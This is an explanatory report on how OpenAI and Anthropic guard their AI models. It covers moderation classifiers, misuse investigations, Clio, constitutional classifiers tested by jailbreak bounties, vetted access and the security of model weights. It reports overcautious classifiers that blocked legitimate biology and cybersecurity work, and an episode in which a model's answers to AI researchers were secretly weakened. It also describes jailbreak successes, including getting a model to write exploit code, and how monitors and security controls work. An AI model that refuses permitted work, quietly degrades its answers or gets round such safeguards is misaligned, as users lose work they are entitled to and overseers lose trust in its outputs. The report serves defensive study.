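This test favoured OpenAI because it used OpenAI's own definitions, which only roughly matched Perspective's for sexual content and harassment. On comments that Jigsaw had assembled, Perspective did better in four of five categories. On text from OpenAI's customers, a version of OpenAI's model that the researchers trained for a separate experiment scored 0.94 for sexual content but only 0.45 for harassment, and OpenAI held the harassment category back from the first public release. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the model in those languages.

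### Labelling in Kenya

OpenAI bought some of its labels from Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, as Perrigo (2023) reported in the Time magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which graphically described child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's work contributed to a detector that it later built into ChatGPT. The dates and subjects suggest that this detector was the moderation classifier or a closely related one.

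OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The roughly three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama said that its workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74, and that the $12.50 also had to cover other costs, including buildings and team leaders.

Sama and its workers also disagreed about the workload. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. OpenAI paid very little per passage on either account, 45 to 75 cents by the workers' figures and about $1.60 by Sama's.

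All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions of a passage he had read. The workers described counselling as rare and unhelpful, but Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. Sama had begun a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and had delivered 1,400 for $787.50. A billing document classed some as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Workers told Perrigo that managers gave them another reason for the cancellation, a Time article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and the others lost their jobs. OpenAI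 did not pay the full $200,000, and said the contracts were worth about $150,000.

### From human labels to model labels

OpenAI announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that the classifier would be free to developers, and it has kept its moderation service free since. It also uses the service to check custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. By late 2024, a newer model, omni-moderation-latest, could classify images as well as text, and *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) tested it on both.

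General-purpose models also took over part of the labellers' work. OpenAI's technical account of GPT-4 describes how the company had the model sort test passages according to a draft rule, then studied the wrong answers to find gaps in the rule's wording. GPT-4 also labelled training examples for people to review.

Using AI models to help write the definitions, label the training data and recheck flagged content should reduce the number of people who have to read descriptions of torture for a living. It may also make the filters less independent, because if the models are related, a misunderstanding at the start can pass through every later stage.

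### Threat intelligence

A classifier can flag a prompt, but finding out who wrote it and what they did with the answer requires an investigation. Both companies publish some of their investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes a case from Bangladesh that shows how much one person can do with a chatbot and a short program.

The person behind the operation lived in Gaibandha District and rotated between 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection and usage limits. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request false news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and attacked its opponents. They were meant for livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. The operator wrote in a private note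 that "no one knows the news is fake", and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories.

Anthropic banned the accounts. It expected the operator to return under new names, so it also built detectors for the operation's patterns of behaviour. It found videos on several channels that matched the output, but could not identify all the channels that had published it. It found no sign that the party was involved.

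Anthropic rated the operation on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations by how far their content spreads. It chose Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, although it had no evidence of a wider audience. It put a Malaysian operation with about a thousand fake accounts in Category Two because the content had not spread to authentic communities. The two ratings are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the categories depend a good deal on the investigator's judgment.

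OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a Russian operation that the company named "Dark Clark". The operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was these local hires' own research. The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

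The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A classifier trained to find propaganda might not flag these reports, but they gave investigators the operators' own description of the operation. Bot Mutiny, a small news blog, adds that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest level it had disrupted up to then. Some of the evidence that the operation succeeded came from the operators, who had an obvious reason to impress their superior.

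Abusers may use different AI models for different tasks, as OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so neither company can see a whole operation from its own records. The companies therefore exchange information. A tip from OpenAI about a banned user who had come back led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion.

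Investigators also have to avoid linking operations without enough evidence. In another threat report, OpenAI found that an account from one Chinese operation had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier one. It decided this was not enough to prove a connection.

The published cases are a poor guide to how much abuse there is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and a company cannot report an operation it never noticed. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in its September report involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. This may be because their safeguards kept abusers away, or because skilled abusers escaped detection.

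### The privacy cost and Clio

This monitoring depends on access to conversations that users may think of as private, including those about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to use personal data, including prompts, to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. False alarms therefore intrude on users' privacy as well as taking up staff time. In the invented example, staff would read nearly 100,000 innocent conversations a day with one filter and about 500 with two.

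Anthropic built Clio partly to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues explain how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that lie close together.
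3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups into broader topics that an analyst can explore on a map.

Clio also discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model deletes any group whose description still contains private information. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final descriptions.

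Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that price, a company with 10 million conversations a day could process all of them for about $4,900 a day, or $1.8 million a year, which is far less than the wages of a thousand reviewers in San Francisco.

Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say that such guarantees are difficult to apply to its detailed written descriptions, and that its safeguards could fail together. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from the summaries. It describes Clio's final check as a language model that scores each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, so this check can also fail if the model overlooks an identifying detail.

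Anthropic also removes some of Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool for enforcement. In these runs, it keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff have access. Anthropic needs to identify accounts to ban them, but the reassuring results from the privacy test do not apply to enforcement runs.

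Through those runs, Anthropic has found abuse that simpler tools might have missed. In one, it found accounts using the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and in another, people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 American elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed in that period was ordinary campaigning, which its rules banned at the time. Clio's groupings can be wrong, so Anthropic had people check suspicious groups and did not ban accounts based on a grouping alone.

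Clio is much less useful against a lone abuser, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A single request for help with a serious attack may not be enough to form a group. Anthropic also excluded some accounts from Clio, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data, so Clio would miss an abuser inside one of those organisations.

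## Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic use the methods of ordinary abuse monitoring to guard against biological and cyber misuse, but set them far more strictly. A spam filter that misses one spam email in twenty is still useful, but the same miss rate would be much more worrying in a system meant to stop people from getting help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. These safeguards are part of product safety because they run on customers' requests, and part of frontier safety because they target the severe harms named in the companies' safety frameworks.

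OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. Both companies' frameworks make a model's release depend on adequate protections, so an inadequate filter can delay a product, which gives the commercial side of each company a reason to want safeguards research done.

### How constitutional classifiers work

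A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. These are much more dangerous than a jailbreak that works on one question in ten. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them because they can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

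Anthropic's method starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Listing permitted topics keeps the classifiers from blocking everything related to chemistry.

A version of Claude without safety training then writes questions on the constitution's topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreaking techniques, and a model generates further attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless material collected from contractors. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier had needed people to read and label disturbing text.

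Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks Claude's answer as it is generated and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Checking during generation lets users read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for it to be completed.

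The output classifier learns to predict whether an answer will turn out to be harmful, because in training every token is given the label of the whole answer. Early in training, Anthropic scores the classifier on its estimate at the current token, then gradually switches to its highest estimate so far in the answer. This matches real use, where the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer.

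### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom about 183 actively took part. Each tried to find one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

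A model compared each answer with one from an unprotected Claude and passed it if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail. Participants knew how the system was built and learned which of their first answers had passed, so they had more help than most real attackers would get.

They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, and none answered more than five in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Many of the best scores came from exploiting the automatic grading, for instance with very long answers, so the reports probably contained less dangerous information than their scores suggest.

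The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested it with machine-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

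The headline results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused nearly half of all requests. The practical version was tested only against automated attacks and covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

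### A cheaper version

Anthropic's first classifier system would have increased the compute needed to run Claude by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this overhead and fixed a weakness in the first system, which judged prompts and answers separately and so could miss attacks that made each look harmless by itself. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair.

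The researchers next put a smaller classifier in front, which read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. As Claude writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

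p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

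In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those cases, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two classifiers would be.

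The researchers compared four systems. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single method could get a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Compute relative to first generation | High-risk weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
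| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well documented. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if used to guard Claude Opus 4. Whether refusals fell, and by how much, depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The table shows a drop of about a third from the first generation, but both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

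The evidence for better protection is weaker, because testers found so few serious weaknesses. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Bounty programmes can also miss what better-equipped attackers find. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unprotected model, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

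### The Safeguards Research Team

After releasing the first classifiers in early 2025, Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team on its alignment science blog. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the 2025 paper, led nine other members. The team would study resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and ways to monitor for misuse by customers and misaligned behaviour by models.

The team works closely with the larger Safeguards organisation. Its researchers help decide which threats to prepare for, and learn quickly whether their methods work on real traffic. The work also came to combine research and engineering. The second classifier paper credits 14 of its 29 authors with building infrastructure for the probes and classifiers.

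In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from "various teams" to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not name the teams, so it is unclear whether alignment and interpretability lost people.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also checks biology requests in two stages, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. A fast classifier first identifies conversations about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines them. OpenAI's first stage has a simpler task than Anthropic's, which screens for attempts to get around the safeguards, but it has to send many harmless conversations, such as homework questions, to the second stage.

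In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack, but added protections as a precaution. OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests, monitored its use automatically, reserved its advanced abilities for trusted users, and used threat intelligence to find abusers. It also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

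OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the higher of the two levels, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If an API customer's activity looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to the model while it reviews the case.

### Switching to a weaker model

OpenAI and Anthropic now send some flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user gained trusted access or the restriction ended.

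Anthropic's Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. When its classifiers detected a risky request in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A malicious user gets only what the weaker model could already provide. An innocent user still gets a useful answer from it, so false alarms do less harm and the company can tolerate more of them. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

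Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's system to find its weaknesses. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign work, such as installing security updates, should get through.

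Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything, including those in biology. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, but biologists can also be charged for legitimate requests that are blocked by mistake.

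### Complaints from legitimate researchers

Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked almost everything on the subject. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said it had known this would frustrate people with good reasons to ask, but that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic rewrote the constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

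Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepted that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

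Programmers had the same problem with cyber safeguards. Vaughan found dozens of reports from Codex users whose legitimate work had set off OpenAI's classifier. Anthropic loosened its rules with Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Anthropic's programming tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Both of Anthropic's percentages are relative to the deliberately strict safeguards it launched with, which makes the later safeguards look more permissive than they are.

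The angriest complaints came from AI researchers. Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's help with building advanced language models by weakening its answers without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that critics thought users should either get the help they asked for or be told that they wouldn't. Hidden limits also make false alarms almost impossible to report, because a researcher can't distinguish a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

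Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and began showing users when it switched to a weaker model. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic has kept it for a narrow set of tasks, including the design of specialised AI chips.

### Vetted access

A classifier can detect a request to break into a server, but not whether the server's owner has agreed to it. Both companies therefore verify some customers' identities and loosen the restrictions for those they approve.

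OpenAI's programme for security professionals is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI offers its most permissive models by invitation. Approved defenders can get help with tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works, but OpenAI still blocks requests for help stealing passwords. The more permissive models may be harder to use under contracts that prevent OpenAI from keeping a customer's data, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported.

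Anthropic divided its own programme into three tiers in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and the US government helps review new applicants for Specialized Access. Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It aims to answer applications within seven business days, though a security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) got approval the same day Claude blocked his work.

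Vetting also creates a risk, because an attacker who takes over an approved account gets its looser restrictions. Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication and generally requires them to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It has given members with Defense Access until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant authentication.

Biologists have fewer options. In April 2026 OpenAI offered new life-sciences models to selected companies. Applicants needed a legitimate research purpose and strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Vetted organisations can also apply to use OpenAI's mainline models for biology, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, while its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate application. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience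 with Rosalind Biodefense* offers developers and government partners access to build defences against biological threats.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. By August 2026 it had enrolled the first participants, but other biologists and chemists were still limited to its Opus models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the version with looser restrictions for approved users, only to a set of American organisations. Researchers in other countries had to wait, even if they had an excellent reason to use it, such as vaccine research.

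### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, test Anthropic's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), their staff tried early versions of the classifiers before release, compared models with and without protection, read internal documents on known weaknesses, and saw the classifiers' scores as they tested.

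This gave the institutes far more information than the bounty hunters had, and they found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than patch a single flaw. The institutes' testing was voluntary. This account of it comes from Anthropic, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

Quartz (2026) reported that the US government, AISI and outside organisations also spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release on 9 June 2026, and that none found a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government placed both models under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable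 way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

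If so, the government had shut down a model whose protections the government's own testers rated highly. Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could discover the method. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools goes in the lowest level. Going by Anthropic's account, the finding in the Amazon report would probably belong there, so the company has an interest in governments adopting the scale.

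Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

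## Protecting model weights and internal systems

Classifiers and account bans don't work against someone who has stolen the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why someone might steal them. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

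### What a security department defends

Weights are in some ways the easiest asset to guard. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so a copy of its weights is slow to move and hard to hide, and most staff can do their jobs without direct access to them.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that knowledge of them is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a spy can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Stolen weights are ready to run, but a thief who steals only a method still has to pay for the data and compute to use it.

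The department also protects customers' data, which can include private conversations and unreleased software. It protects staff accounts and laptops too, and attackers often start with staff. RAND cites the break-in at LastPass, which stores people's passwords. It began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

Possible attackers range from intelligence services to teenagers trying out hacking tools. They also include employees, who may already have access that an outsider would spend months trying to get.

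### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. It defined a security level, or SL, for each group and listed the protections a company would probably need to withstand attackers in that group. Each level includes all the protections from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
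|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
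| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, its top security level, impossible to achieve. Some of the equipment did not exist yet, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later proposal that builds on RAND's work, is a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements for data centres where researchers could still work productively.

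The levels are informed judgments. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 protections would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Evidence could not settle the argument because, according to the national security experts among them, most attacks of this kind never become public.

A company also can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. Even excellent encryption does little good if a researcher has left an unprotected copy of the weights elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI developers' weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. The speaker named no company. This practice would not meet even SL2.

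### The main controls and what they cost researchers

**Restricted access.** A company can give researchers a tool that runs experiments on a model without letting them copy the model. In October 2024 Anthropic planned such tools, along with several levels of clearance for sensitive information. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

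These restrictions probably hinder interpretability researchers most, because they need to see what happens inside a model, while product engineers can often work with its answers alone. Engineers can build tools that show what happens inside, but a researcher with a new idea may have to wait for an engineer to add the feature.

Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on staff computers. This blocks much malicious software, but researchers may have to ask before trying a new program.

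**Two-person approval.** Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company's employees get access to model weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else to approve the request.

The main drawback of requiring approval for access is the wait. Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a week, and each request takes the researcher 15 minutes and the approver 5. That comes to about 133 hours a week, or more than three full-time jobs. The delay would matter most when a training run fails overnight while the approvers are asleep.

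Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects its weights, and uses Claude to help with routine ones. Using Claude saves engineers time, but it also means an AI model helps guard the systems that hold AI models, which is a reason to keep people in charge of the most sensitive changes.

**Limits on outgoing data.** Model weights are far larger than the text a model sends to customers, so a company can restrict how fast data leaves its secure computers without cutting off customers. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would stretch the theft to about 18 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing. The slower connection could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text per second.

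Researchers notice the limit when they need to move other large files, such as training data or the results of an experiment. Some of RAND's experts thought companies could use such limits with little disruption, while others expected them to fail to stop thieves and to severely harm legitimate work. When Anthropic announced its limits in May 2025, it called them "preliminary" and hoped to tighten them until undetected theft became very difficult. Setting them up had already forced the company to work out where its data was going.

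From SL4 upwards, RAND recommends building the most important limits into hardware, because a skilled attacker may be able to change software that enforces them. It also recommends confidential computing, in which special chips protect data while a program is using it, so that someone who has taken over the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technology, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use.

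The strictest hardware rules could be very inconvenient. At SL5, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault in a product, so an outage that might otherwise last an hour could go on much longer.

To detect insider threats, security staff record who uses the weights and look for unusual behaviour. They can also set traps. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights, which no honest employee would have a reason to open. RAND's SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, which could easily damage trust in a company where colleagues are used to sharing their work.

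Secrecy inside a company can also weaken its checks on safety. Anthropic used to promise all staff with ordinary clearance the complete versions of its risk reports, which assess how its models might cause catastrophic harm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises the complete version to at least 200 employees, or about 4% of the workforce that September, and a lightly redacted one to the rest. The change reduces the number of people who can leak the redacted material, but also the number who can spot mistakes in it.

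### OpenAI after the 2023 breach

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but did not announce the breach publicly or inform the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

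The breach shows that training methods can leak even when the weights stay safe. A limit on outgoing data would have done little to stop it, because a conversation about a new training technique contains very little data.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. A lone hacker had already stolen technical details from OpenAI, so the company had good reason to worry about intelligence services. The disagreement over security became public in 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said the memo was part of the reason, but OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

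By July 2025 OpenAI had become much stricter about security, according to the Financial Times. Employees could discuss some projects only with colleagues who had clearance for them. OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, blocked outside connections unless staff had approved them, and used fingerprint scanners to control access to parts of its offices. It had also hired more security staff and increased protection at its data centres.

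The newspaper reported that OpenAI had sped up these changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation. Fingerprint scanners and offline computers don't stop distillation, because a company doing it buys answers through the same API as everyone else. The new rules were better suited to stopping spies and leaks, but they also made it harder for researchers on different projects to learn from each other.

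### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. The security part of the protections added more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says these controls should stop thieves including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state-backed hackers who attack many targets at once. It excludes both states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources. This standard is close to RAND's SL3.

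Anthropic's standard differs from RAND's SL3 mainly in that it covers only "basic" insiders, rather than insiders in general. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic's definition of these includes anyone who has standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore leaves out the employees who could most easily steal a model, although two-person approval should make theft harder for them too.

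Anthropic argued that its main concern at this level was many people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the total risk. This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer, but much less convincing if the thief posts the weights online, because one theft could then give everyone an unguarded copy that Anthropic could never take back.

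Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the early design of the new system. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI development would have needed at least enough security to stop thieves with the resources of a state. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for all developers whose models reach a similar threshold, but does not promise to reach that level alone. It promises to maintain or improve its Level 3 protections, and says it no longer wants to set the controls for future levels in advance.

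Anthropic's reason is that if it paused to improve its security while less careful companies carried on, the least careful would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, since one company's pause doesn't make another company's weights any safer. But it also means that Anthropic's promise is weakest under intense competition, when a company is most likely to cut corners.

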